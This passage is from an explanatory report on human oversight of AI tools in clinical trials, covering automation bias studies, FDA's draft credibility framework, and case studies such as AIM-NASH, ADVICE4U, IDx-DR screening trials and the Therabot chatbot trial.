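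Physicians are also susceptible to automation bias when they are trained and can choose whether to use the AI. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

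Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The comparison group had good advice, so a physician who spotted and ignored a wrong recommendation still lacked the help that group received. The difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the design cannot separate them. The average also includes three cases without errors, so the drop in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

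The bad advice itself seems to cause at least some of the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Better warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers derived the rating and the traffic light from three other language models, so physicians may have partly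 replaced their reliance on one AI with reliance on several. It would be useful to know how physicians respond when the light is green but the advice is wrong.

### Do these results apply to research staff?

The pharmacists and physicians in these experiments were making the kind of decision their profession trains them to make, on cases where no patient could be harmed. Research coordinators work with real people and usually check criteria instead of making diagnoses. Their task is easier in some ways. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a patient's last potassium result was below a limit, and a coordinator who can open the laboratory record can check it without relying on the tool.

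Other criteria are much harder to verify. Somebody may have to read ten years of notes to confirm that a patient has never had a serious reaction to a class of drugs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs. Both findings are a concern for trial sites, where a coordinator may be screening patients for a disease she has no clinical training in.

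Errors are also likely to be rarer at a site than in these experiments. A physician who sees errors in half her cases has a fair chance of becoming suspicious, but a coordinator who sees one in every fifty charts may stop expecting them. However, the coordinator would also have fewer chances to be misled.

The oncology evaluation by Parikh and colleagues, in which AI help made human pre-screening more accurate, is closer to a trial site's work than any of these experiments. It suggests that the average benefit carries over to research. The tendency to follow wrong advice probably does too, but it could be much stronger or weaker at a trial site. TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but Wójcik and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown whether such gains transfer to routine site work.

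### How decision support becomes an AI-driven decision

A site can introduce a tool as decision support and find a year later that the tool is effectively making the decisions, even though nobody has amended the protocol.

Workload is the most likely cause. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* reports that manual screening for cancer trials takes about 120 minutes per patient. According to MDLinx's *Inside the shift*, MSK-MATCH, a tool at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, cut the time for cases requiring manual review from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. Hospitals buy such tools to save this time. A manager may then give the coordinator three more trials or not replace a colleague who leaves. After that, she doesn't have time to go back to reading charts in full, even if she distrusts the tool. Forty-three seconds is long enough to confirm a passage the tool found, but hardly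 long enough to search for one it missed.

Ranking has a similar effect without any explicit recommendation. Suppose a tool lists 200 patients in order of likely eligibility, and the coordinator has time to read only the first 40 charts before recruitment closes. She makes a real decision about each of those 40. But by directing her attention to them, the ranking has excluded the other 160, although the tool never classified any of them as ineligible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that studies of screening and triage were more likely than studies of diagnosis to examine whether AI helped direct staff's attention.

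A software update can change defaults, so that an eligibility form that used to start blank now opens with "eligible" already selected and a supporting quotation beneath it. If the coordinator has to type a reason for changing the answer but not for accepting it, agreeing is quicker. Eligibility is now an AI-driven decision, and the site should meet the conditions for effective oversight of such decisions.

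### Which records would reveal the change?

A site can detect this drift if its software logs each output, the coordinator's final decision and the time she spent. Review times are the easiest to collect, but a fall from ten minutes per chart to one could mean that she has become skilled at using the tool or that she has stopped reading. If she spends as long on complicated histories as on simple ones, she is probably not checking either kind.

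Recording a reviewer's decision both before and after she sees the AI's output provides better evidence, because it shows directly when the AI changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians this way. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' second answers were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect.

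Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also change their decision, and researchers disagree about whether it helps. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their initial judgement, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better with the advice from the start and rarely revised a judgement once they had made it. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust fell most when the software wrongly challenged a correct decision. A site that only wants to monitor its tool could ask for a prior decision on a random sample of charts and keep the usual workflow for the rest.

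The override rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. It is easy to report but also easy to misread, because it depends on three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes (*c*), and the share of correct outputs that she changes by mistake (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A low override rate can result from an excellent tool, an inattentive reviewer, or some mixture of the two. For example, two sites might have reviewers who never change a correct output. At the first site, the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches every error. At the second, the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in five. Both sites report an override rate of 2%, but the second reviewer misses 80 errors per 1,000 outputs.

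An override rate close to the tool's known error rate is not conclusive either. The pharmacists' results imply that those with the black-box display overrode about 17 of every 100 recommendations, when 18 were wrong. About two of those 17 overrides rejected good advice, and the pharmacists followed between three and four of the wrong recommendations. A high override rate can reflect either a poor tool or a reviewer who has lost confidence in a good one.

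To interpret the rate, a site needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. It could have a second person review a random sample of charts without seeing the tool's output, or add test charts with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The sample has to include charts that the tool rejected. If staff open only the charts it passes, they cannot override a wrong rejection, and the site could report a flawless record of human review while eligible patients are not invited.

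## What changes when the AI drives the decision and a human oversees it?

When the AI sets the default, as with the pre-filled eligibility form, the human checks the decision instead of making it. The sponsor therefore has to show that the model is accurate enough to set the default or that the reviewer catches enough of its errors, and preferably both.

### The FDA's credibility framework

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way for sponsors to do the first of these. It covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions since 2016 that had AI components. HHS's database still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not bind sponsors.

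The FDA excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, as long as it does not affect patient safety or the reliability of the results. The agency also excludes the protection of human subjects, although it tells sponsors to consider that protection. Completing the whole process therefore shows that a model is credible for a particular job, but not that the study treats its participants acceptably.

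The process has seven steps, and the FDA illustrates the first three with a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In the example, every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The data showed that some had been at low risk, so the sponsor wants to use a model to identify who can go home.

Step 1 is to define the question of interest. In this example, the question is which participants are at low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring. In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question, including whether other evidence will also count. Here, the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its prediction alone determines who stays for inpatient monitoring.

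Step 3 is to assess the model risk, meaning the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The sponsor rates two things independently:

- **Model influence** is how much the model's evidence contributes to the answer, relative to all the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, considering both its severity and its probability.

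Model risk rises with either rating. In the monitoring example, influence is high because the model alone determines where a participant spends the night. The consequence is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment, so the model risk is high. The FDA gives no numerical cut-offs and leaves the ratings to expert judgement.

A second example, from manufacturing, shows how to lower the risk. An AI system inspects images of drug vials to check that each holds the right volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

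The direct measurement lowers the model's influence because it is separate evidence. By the same logic, a physician's approval lowers that influence only if she adds evidence of her own, for example by examining the participant. If she just reads the model's score and signs, the score is still the only evidence.

In step 4, the sponsor plans how to establish that the model is credible, with stricter performance criteria for riskier models. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If a human is part of the process, the FDA wants the evaluation to consider "the performance of the human-AI team", not just that of the model. This is probably the most useful sentence in the guidance for AI-driven decisions, because it means the reviewer's contribution should be measured too.

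The sponsor then carries out the plan (step 5), documents the results and any deviations (step 6), and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use (step 7). If it is not, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. In the monitoring example, the sponsor might add a blood test a few hours after the dose, or go back to keeping everyone in hospital.

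### What a physician's review adds

The monitoring model, as the FDA describes it, is autonomous AI. If a named physician had to confirm each discharge, the discharges would be AI-driven decisions instead. Some invented numbers show how much difference the physician could make.

Suppose the trial enrols 400 participants, of whom 20 (5%) are at high risk. The model's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 18 of them and misses two. Its specificity, the share of low-risk people it correctly clears, is 80%, so it clears 304 of the other 380 and flags 76. It therefore sends 306 people home, two of them at high risk, and keeps 94 in hospital.

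| Arrangement (invented numbers) | High-risk participants sent home | Participants spared the hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays, as in the earlier trials | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 2 | 306 |
| Physician catches both missed participants | 0 | 304 |
| Physician catches one | 1 | 305 |
| Physician catches neither | 2 | 306 |

If the physician catches neither, the outcome is the same as for the model alone, although the protocol now describes a human safeguard.

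To catch both, she would have to find two people among the 306 the model cleared. Reviewing every file at five minutes each would take more than 25 hours. If she instead held back 30 of these people at random as a precaution, she would have only about a one in ten chance of including any particular missed participant. She needs information that distinguishes those two from everyone else.

Her review could also make things worse. Only 18 of the 94 flagged participants are at high risk, so about four flags in five are false alarms, and she may come to distrust them. If she sent ten flagged people home at random, about two would be at high risk, which would cancel the benefit of catching the two high-risk people the model missed. The protocol could prevent this by letting her keep unflagged people in hospital but not discharge flagged ones. The 76 low-risk people the model flagged would then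 stay in hospital unnecessarily.

The trial's safety record would be weak evidence of whether the review worked. If each high-risk participant had a one in five chance of the reaction, there would be a 64% chance that neither of the two people at home had it. The sponsor could easily finish the trial without an incident and credit the physician's review, even though the physician had caught nothing.

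The model's sensitivity is uncertain too. If the developers had tested it on only 20 high-risk people and it found 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%. At 70%, the model would send six high-risk participants home instead of two.

The sponsor could test the physician and the model together on records from the earlier trials, where everyone stayed in hospital and staff recorded who had the reaction. But the model misses only two people in every 400, so the sponsor would need about 10,000 records to see how physicians handle 50 misses. A smaller test with extra misses would be cheaper but less realistic.

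### AIM-NASH and the pathologist

Researchers have measured a human-AI team this way using AIM-NASH, a tool that scores liver biopsies from people with MASH. In this disease, fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. MASH used to be called NASH, and the developer, PathAI (2025), has renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. The scores help determine who enters a MASH trial and whether the drug appears to work.

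European and US regulators have both qualified the tool, which means they accept it for a stated use in drug trials. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes it as an aid to a single central pathologist, who confirms that the sample is usable, looks for other abnormalities, and accepts or rejects each of the tool's four scores. FDA (2025) announced its qualification in December, its first for an AI drug development tool. Under the US terms, pathologists remain responsible for interpreting the results and review the entire slide before accepting or rejecting the scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*.

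PathAI's main validation study, on about 1,500 biopsies from completed trials, suggests that the pathologist changes very little, although both descriptions make her sound like the decision-maker. Expert panels set a reference score for each biopsy. The researchers then measured agreement with that score using weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and near misses get partial credit.

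| Feature | Pathologists alone | Tool alone | Pathologist reviewing the tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat (steatosis) | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Swollen, damaged cells (ballooning) | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Scarring (fibrosis) | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool clearly outperformed individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which experts disagree most. Adding the pathologist's review raised kappa, the measure of agreement, by at most 0.017, for scarring, and the confidence intervals overlap. However, kappa only covers biopsies that received a score, so it does not reflect the pathologist's contribution in rejecting an unusable sample or noticing a different disease.

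The pathologist changes so few scores partly because of the rules for rejecting them. In the workflow that the EMA accepted, she signs off the tool's score if hers is within one point of it. If they differ by two points, a second pathologist reviews the slide with her to reach a consensus, and if they cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final. In the validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in 0.27% to 1.83%. At those rates, in a trial with 1,000 biopsies, the tool's scarring score would stand in well over 100 cases where the pathologist would have given a different one, and about 18 cases would go to a second pathologist.

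A one-point difference can determine whether a participant counts as a success or enters the trial at all. One of the two main outcomes in a phase 3 trial of the MASH drug resmetirom was an improvement of at least one stage in scarring, without worsening of the disease's overall activity score. If the tool's scores show a one-stage improvement and the pathologist's show none, the participant can count as a success for the drug. Ballooning is scored only from 0 to 2, so a pathologist can never differ by two points from a tool score of 1. But MASH trials commonly require a ballooning score of at least 1 to enrol, so the tool's score can admit a participant whom the pathologist would have scored 0.

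The two-point rule is reasonable because individual pathologists are inconsistent, and letting them adjust every score would bring back the variability the tool is meant to reduce. In a separate part of the validation, pairs of pathologists gave the same scarring stage to 61.5% of slides, whereas the tool gave the same stage to 86.8% when different sites scanned the same slide. The rule probably makes the trial's measurements more consistent, but it also means the pathologist checks only for gross errors, which the phrase "accepting or rejecting" does not convey.

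The tool's errors also tend towards including patients. Compared with individual pathologists, assisted reading was 9.3 percentage points better at recognising patients with stage 2 or 3 scarring, whom MASH trials often want, and 8.6 points worse at excluding everyone else. A trial would admit more suitable patients but also more unsuitable ones, and a one-stage disagreement would not keep the unsuitable ones out.

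Fewer people also do the checking. MASH trials commonly use two expert readers, with a third to settle disagreements, and the EMA expects one pathologist with the tool to replace that panel. In an exploratory comparison, assisted reading agreed with the reference slightly less than a second panel did, but the difference was within the margin the EMA accepts. The agency advises sponsors to check whether the drug's apparent effect changes if they use the tool's scores for the rejected slides. The same check would be useful for one-point disagreements, which are far more common.

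### ADVICE4U and insulin doses

In AIM-NASH, a wrong score mostly affects enrolment and the trial's results, whereas in ADVICE4U the AI's output directly affected participants' treatment. ADVICE4U, a randomised trial (Nimri et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2020), recruited 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Participants received remote adjustments to their insulin doses every three weeks for six months. For half of them, software proposed the adjustments and physicians approved them. For the other half, physicians worked out the adjustments themselves.

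Participants spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range in the software group and 51.6% in the physician group, so the software met the trial's standard for being no worse. The physician group had three severe diabetes-related adverse events and the software group had none, but three events are too few to show that the software was safer.

These results support the combination of software and physician approval, which is what a sponsor would be expected to test under the FDA's draft. They do not show how much the approval contributed, because no group received the software's adjustments without it. The physicians may have prevented some dangerous doses, or the adjustments they approved may already have been sound. An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow such a group, because software would be changing teenagers' insulin doses without review. Researchers could instead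 record every adjustment that the physicians changed, and ask independent specialists to judge both versions without knowing which was the software's.

Insulin adjustment is also relatively easy to oversee. Participants with glucose sensors produce new readings all the time, so a poor adjustment can show up within days and the physician can correct it. By contrast, a pathologist who approves a wrong biopsy score may never learn of the error.

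### What a reviewer needs

An overseer can protect participants only if she has the information, competence, time and authority to disagree with the AI, and another option when she does. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but naming an overseer does not give her any of these.

The physician overseeing the model should have information that the model lacks. If she sees only the laboratory values that the monitoring model used, she may spot a data-entry error, but she has little basis for a better prediction. If she talks to the participant, she may learn that he felt faint after the dose or lives alone, two hours from the hospital. AIM-NASH shows pathologists where it found each feature using coloured overlays, which they rated as useful or very useful in roughly 35% to 44% of cases. The overlays come from the same software as the scores, so the pathologist still has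 to search the rest of the slide for anything the tool missed.

Expertise in the disease is necessary but may not be enough. The pathologists in the AIM-NASH validation studies had from four to more than 30 years of experience, and they still disagreed. Of the image areas where at least one of three specialists identified ballooning, all three identified it in only 55.1%. A reviewer also needs to know how the tool tends to fail. A pathologist who knows that assisted reading lets in more patients outside stages 2 and 3 can check borderline cases more carefully.

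The time a reviewer has for each case depends on when cases arrive as well as how many there are. If a site doses 20 participants in one afternoon, the monitoring model will typically clear about 15 of them to go home that evening, so the physician has all of those files to review at once. Someone who reviews insulin doses every three weeks can spread the work out. A sponsor can help by staggering the doses, or by making an overnight stay the default for anyone whose file the physician has not reviewed.

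Reviewers need the authority to correct the errors that matter. Before limiting a reviewer's power to override the AI, as the two-point rule does, a sponsor should check which wrong decisions the reviewer would be unable to correct. Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than the rules give them. A junior physician who has to phone the sponsor to justify every extra night in hospital will probably request fewer of them.

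The alternative course is easy to forget because it costs money even when nobody uses it. If the sponsor books exactly 94 beds for the participants the model flags, the physician has no bed for a 95th participant. A physician who rejects an insulin adjustment needs a safe dose to use instead, and a pathologist who rejects a score needs a colleague available to read the slide.

### Can oversight legitimise a flawed tool?

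Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on algorithms used by governments, not researchers. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the evidence suggests they cannot, partly because of automation bias.

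Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. The promise of a human check reassures people who would otherwise object to a flawed algorithm, so agencies adopt tools they could not justify on their own merits. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

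In the monitoring example, a sponsor might struggle to defend a model that sends two high-risk participants home with no one checking. If the sponsor adds a physician's signature, the plan sounds much safer, and an ethics committee may approve it. But if the physician misses both participants, they face the same danger as they would without her signature, in a trial that might not otherwise have gone ahead.

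Some of the same reasoning appears in the AIM-NASH qualification. PathAI acknowledged that its model's development had not covered certain problems, such as unknown artefacts, slides with very little usable tissue and fragmented biopsies. The EMA considered these gaps relatively unimportant, partly because a qualified pathologist is always involved. It also accepted the coloured overlays, which narrowly missed their accuracy target for ballooning, partly because a human also reads the slide. The agreement figures do not establish that pathologists are good at noticing a fragmented biopsy, although they may well be.

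The best reply to Green is that a flawed tool with a reviewer can still be better than the realistic alternative. Without AIM-NASH, a trial would rely on pathologists who often disagree with each other and who individually matched the reference less well on two of the four features. A reviewer who catches rare and obvious failures that the developers did not anticipate can also be valuable, even if she doesn't improve average accuracy. Trials are better placed than most government agencies to provide the evidence Green asks for, because researchers can test the reviewer and the tool together before anyone relies on them.

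This reply works for AIM-NASH mainly because the tool performed well without the pathologist. It would fail for a tool whose safety depended on a reviewer nobody had tested. A sponsor could meet most of Green's objection by justifying the tool as if the reviewer would catch no errors, and then relying on the reviewer only as far as the evidence allows. For the monitoring model, the sponsor would have to justify sending two high-risk participants home, or keep everyone in hospital until it had shown that physicians can identify such participants.

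## What protects participants when the AI acts on its own?

With autonomous AI, nobody can stop a wrong output before it reaches the participant. Researchers therefore have to protect participants by limiting in advance what the tool can do and by checking the results closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. They have some experience with this, because a small number of trials since the 1980s have used an algorithm to steer new participants towards one treatment or another, with no human review of each allocation.

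### Response-adaptive randomisation

In most randomised trials, a participant's chance of getting each treatment stays the same throughout. In response-adaptive randomisation, an algorithm changes that chance as results come in, so later participants are more likely to get the treatment that seems to be working best. The algorithm is a statistical rule and need not involve AI, although *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that data-dependent allocation is now widespread in machine learning.

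*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes one such rule, which Thompson proposed in 1933. It makes the chance of getting a treatment proportional to the probability that the treatment is the best one. Suppose 20 people have taken drug A and 20 have taken drug B, and 12 recovered on A and eight on B. If the researchers started with no view about either drug, the probability that A is better is about 90%, and that is also the next participant's chance of getting A. With 11 recoveries on A and nine on B, the chance would be about 73%. But even if both drugs cured half of all patients, a gap of two or more recoveries would appear more often than not. If nobody intervened, the rule could assign many people to a drug that had done better only by chance.

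Trial designers have several ways to prevent this. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials that planned to use the method. In 57 of them, the chances of being assigned to each treatment stayed fixed for an initial "burn-in" period, typically covering about a fifth of the participants. In 33, the designers limited how far allocation could shift, usually by reserving a fixed share of participants for the control group.

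Because the researchers fix the rule before anyone enrols, they can also test it on thousands of simulated trials in which they know the better treatment. They count how often the trial reaches the wrong conclusion and how many people get the worse treatment. Designers of 43 of the 65 trials used simulation to work out how their trial would perform. For the other 22, Wilson and colleagues found no information on the method used.

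A data monitoring committee can deal with problems that the algorithm doesn't account for. Only four of the 65 trials clearly used safety data in the algorithm. An algorithm that used only recovery rates would assign more participants to a drug that cured more people, even if it also damaged more livers. The committee can look at both outcomes and recommend stopping the trial, without revealing interim results to the investigators. But protocols are often vague about this human role. Only 31 trials made clear who made interim decisions or recommendations, and only 16 clearly described how they kept interim data confidential.

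It is still unclear how much participants gain. Wilson and colleagues report that no completed trial put more people on the less effective treatments, but they could make this comparison for only 17 of 64 sets of results, and three of those were unclear. Trials were on average about 22% smaller than planned, but most could also adapt in other ways, such as by stopping early, so the reduction was not due to the allocation rule alone.

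Korn and Freidlin argued in 2011 that participants benefit little or not at all from response-adaptive randomisation. A reply in *A historical note* objects that their conclusion depends on assumptions, such as that researchers can observe the outcome quickly. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* warns that giving individuals a better chance of a good outcome may require a larger trial, and suggests fixed or fairly restricted allocation when there are only two treatments. The first trial to use the method, in 1985, had two groups and tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. According to *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials*, it ended with such an extreme imbalance between the groups that its results remain controversial.

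Adaptive allocation is an encouraging precedent, but it is unusually safe for an autonomous decision because even participants allocated the less effective treatment get one that the ethics committee has accepted for everyone in the trial. By contrast, the locked dispenser in the heart-failure example could withhold a tablet from someone who needed it, which no committee would have approved.

### Does the output reach the participant?

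Some studies of autonomous AI only measure its output, while others let it affect people's care. Researchers have done both kinds of study on IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes causes to blood vessels at the back of the eye.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. Before the trial, an outside company locked the software and blocked the manufacturer, which funded the study, from accessing it until the data were final. Practice staff took the retinal photographs after four hours of training. The software sent each diagnosis to a contract research organisation and practice staff never saw it, so a wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy figures without misleading participants or their doctors.

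Among the 819 people with complete results, the software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, and its specificity was 90.7%. The FDA then authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. (The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for it, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.)

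It makes sense to measure accuracy first, so that researchers know the error rates before anyone depends on the tool. This approach is still common. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a rival system with expert readers in more than 1,200 patients. But an accuracy study cannot show what people do after software tells them they have a disease.

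*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes ACCESS, a trial in which the AI's output reached participants. The trial randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had the AI exam in the diabetes clinic and got the result within minutes. The comparison group was referred to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and told why the exam mattered.

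| | AI exam at the clinic | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye exam within six months | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Diagnosed with diabetic eye disease | 25, by the AI | 0, by the eye-care provider |
| "Follow-through" with an eye-care provider | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

The first result follows almost directly from the design. The AI group had the exam on the day they joined, while the others had to arrange a visit elsewhere. The researchers considered a third option, having a human read photographs taken at the clinic, but chose referral because it is the standard of care. The trial therefore supports offering the exam at the clinic more clearly than it supports having AI read the photographs.

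The follow-through rates are also hard to compare. The AI group's rate covers only people who had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the comparison group's covers everyone with a referral. The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, which *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises, made a fairer comparison. All 275 participants had a positive AI result. Half learned of it immediately, and the rest received referral advice later, after a human had graded their images. 51.5% of the first group attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the second. A fast result probably helps, but nearly half of the people who received one did not attend.

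ACCESS used IDx-DR in participants below its authorised minimum age of 22, so a retina specialist also read every image. Judged against the specialist's readings, the software missed no cases of disease and had a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The specialist's review was a safeguard against missed disease, but it could help only after participants had received their results.

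The trial's independent safety board protected participants much less. It met in September 2022, three months after the last participant had enrolled and taken the exam. If the software had been missing disease, the board could have helped trace the people affected but could not have prevented the errors.

### Insulin pumps and therapy chatbots

An eye-screening tool makes one decision per visit, and a specialist can check it the following week, but closed-loop insulin delivery doesn't allow that delay. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the insulin pump in response. At one reading every five minutes, the software could change the dose 288 times a day. In ADVICE4U, by contrast, physicians approved proposed changes every three weeks.

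Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death within hours, possibly while the participant is asleep. An automated insulin system therefore needs its main protections built into the device, such as a maximum dose, automatic suspension when glucose is falling, and an alarm. The participant or a parent who hears the alarm is the backup, because the study doctor may not see the data until the next day. A trial needs to establish whether these people wake up, know what to do and can switch to manual control.

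Therapy chatbots also act many times a day, but their output is free text, which is much harder to limit than a dose. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder either Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or a place on a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional.

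A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are not getting treatment yet. The trial therefore does not show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than a simpler app.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of chatbot studies, reports that clinicians supervised every response when Therabot was tested and stepped in when it produced inappropriate content, such as medical advice. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that participants could write at any time of day. Unless clinicians held each reply for review before it was sent, they could correct a bad one only after the participant had read it. In that case, Therabot would be autonomous AI under close supervision.

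The safety record therefore reflects both the chatbot and its supervisors. A clinic that used Therabot without such supervision could not assume it would be as safe, particularly if the supervising clinicians had stepped in often. Supervision this close is rare, as the review found that most other studies reported no human monitoring while participants used a chatbot.

### The Delphi study and its critics

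*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study on what an ethical trial of autonomous AI requires. A Delphi study seeks agreement among experts over several rounds. The researchers invited 24 people and recruited 14, including ophthalmologists, bioethicists, AI specialists and patient advocates.

In the first round, 12 panellists answered open questions about a description of the ACCESS research. In the second, 10 panellists used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate statements drawn from those answers. Thirteen then took part in a final online meeting, some of them asynchronously.

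Nine statements reached strong agreement, which required at least 80% of the ratings and so could be as few as eight of the ten raters. Panellists agreed that researchers should compare the tool with the care an ophthalmologist would provide, work out how risks fall on different populations, and tell patients if their data may have other uses, such as developing drugs. Two statements reached moderate agreement. One was that a new ethical framework is needed to better anticipate a tool's later effects.

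The panel disagreed on four statements. Three were about whether evaluating clinical AI differs from evaluating any other treatment. Some panellists thought it does, because results may not transfer to other sites or because the benefit depends on access to further care. Others replied that bias, weak consent and poor access are old problems in medicine. The fourth was about whether researchers need to break down cost-effectiveness by population.

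The study ends with nine recommendations:

- Describe how the training data compare with the trial's population.
- Plan subgroup analyses, and decide what difference in performance would require action.
- Include sites like those where clinicians will use the tool.
- Identify barriers that could worsen health inequities.
- Document how patients, clinicians or communities shaped the trial.
- Explain the AI's role in care decisions on the consent form.
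- Compare the tool with current practice.
- Check whether patients can get follow-up care.
- Consider who will bear the costs.

These are reasonable, but none includes naming the person who can suspend the tool during a trial, or planning for a software update. The panel was also small and entirely American, and it considered only one kind of screening.

Two of the study's authors had a stake in the example. Michael Abramoff reported being a director of and consultant to Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes IDx-DR, and Risa Wolf led ACCESS. Both helped conceive the study, although Abramoff is not listed among those who analysed the data. The description given to panellists presented the tool as already shown to be safe, effective and equitable in children, which may have drawn attention away from what should happen when such a tool fails. Still, some panellists wondered whether money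 spent on autonomous screening would do more good elsewhere.

Sullivan's commentary, *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), supplies much of what the recommendations lack. She argues that researchers should evaluate the whole care pathway, from the first photograph to treatment, and compare it with the one patients have now. She also wants protocols to turn general aims into obligations. For example, a protocol might state that researchers will restrict or withdraw the tool if the gap in accuracy between groups reaches a certain size. An independent reviewer could then check whether they did. Sullivan offers no new data, but her demand is a good one, because researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the tool has met.

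### Safeguards that replace case review

Researchers can first restrict where and when the tool acts. IDx-DR gives no diagnosis when the photographs are too poor, and ACCESS would have referred anyone left without a diagnosis for this reason to an eye exam. The referral matters because people whose eyes are hard to photograph may well be ill. In the 2018 study, the software could not assess 33 people whom expert readers could, and ten of them had more than mild disease.

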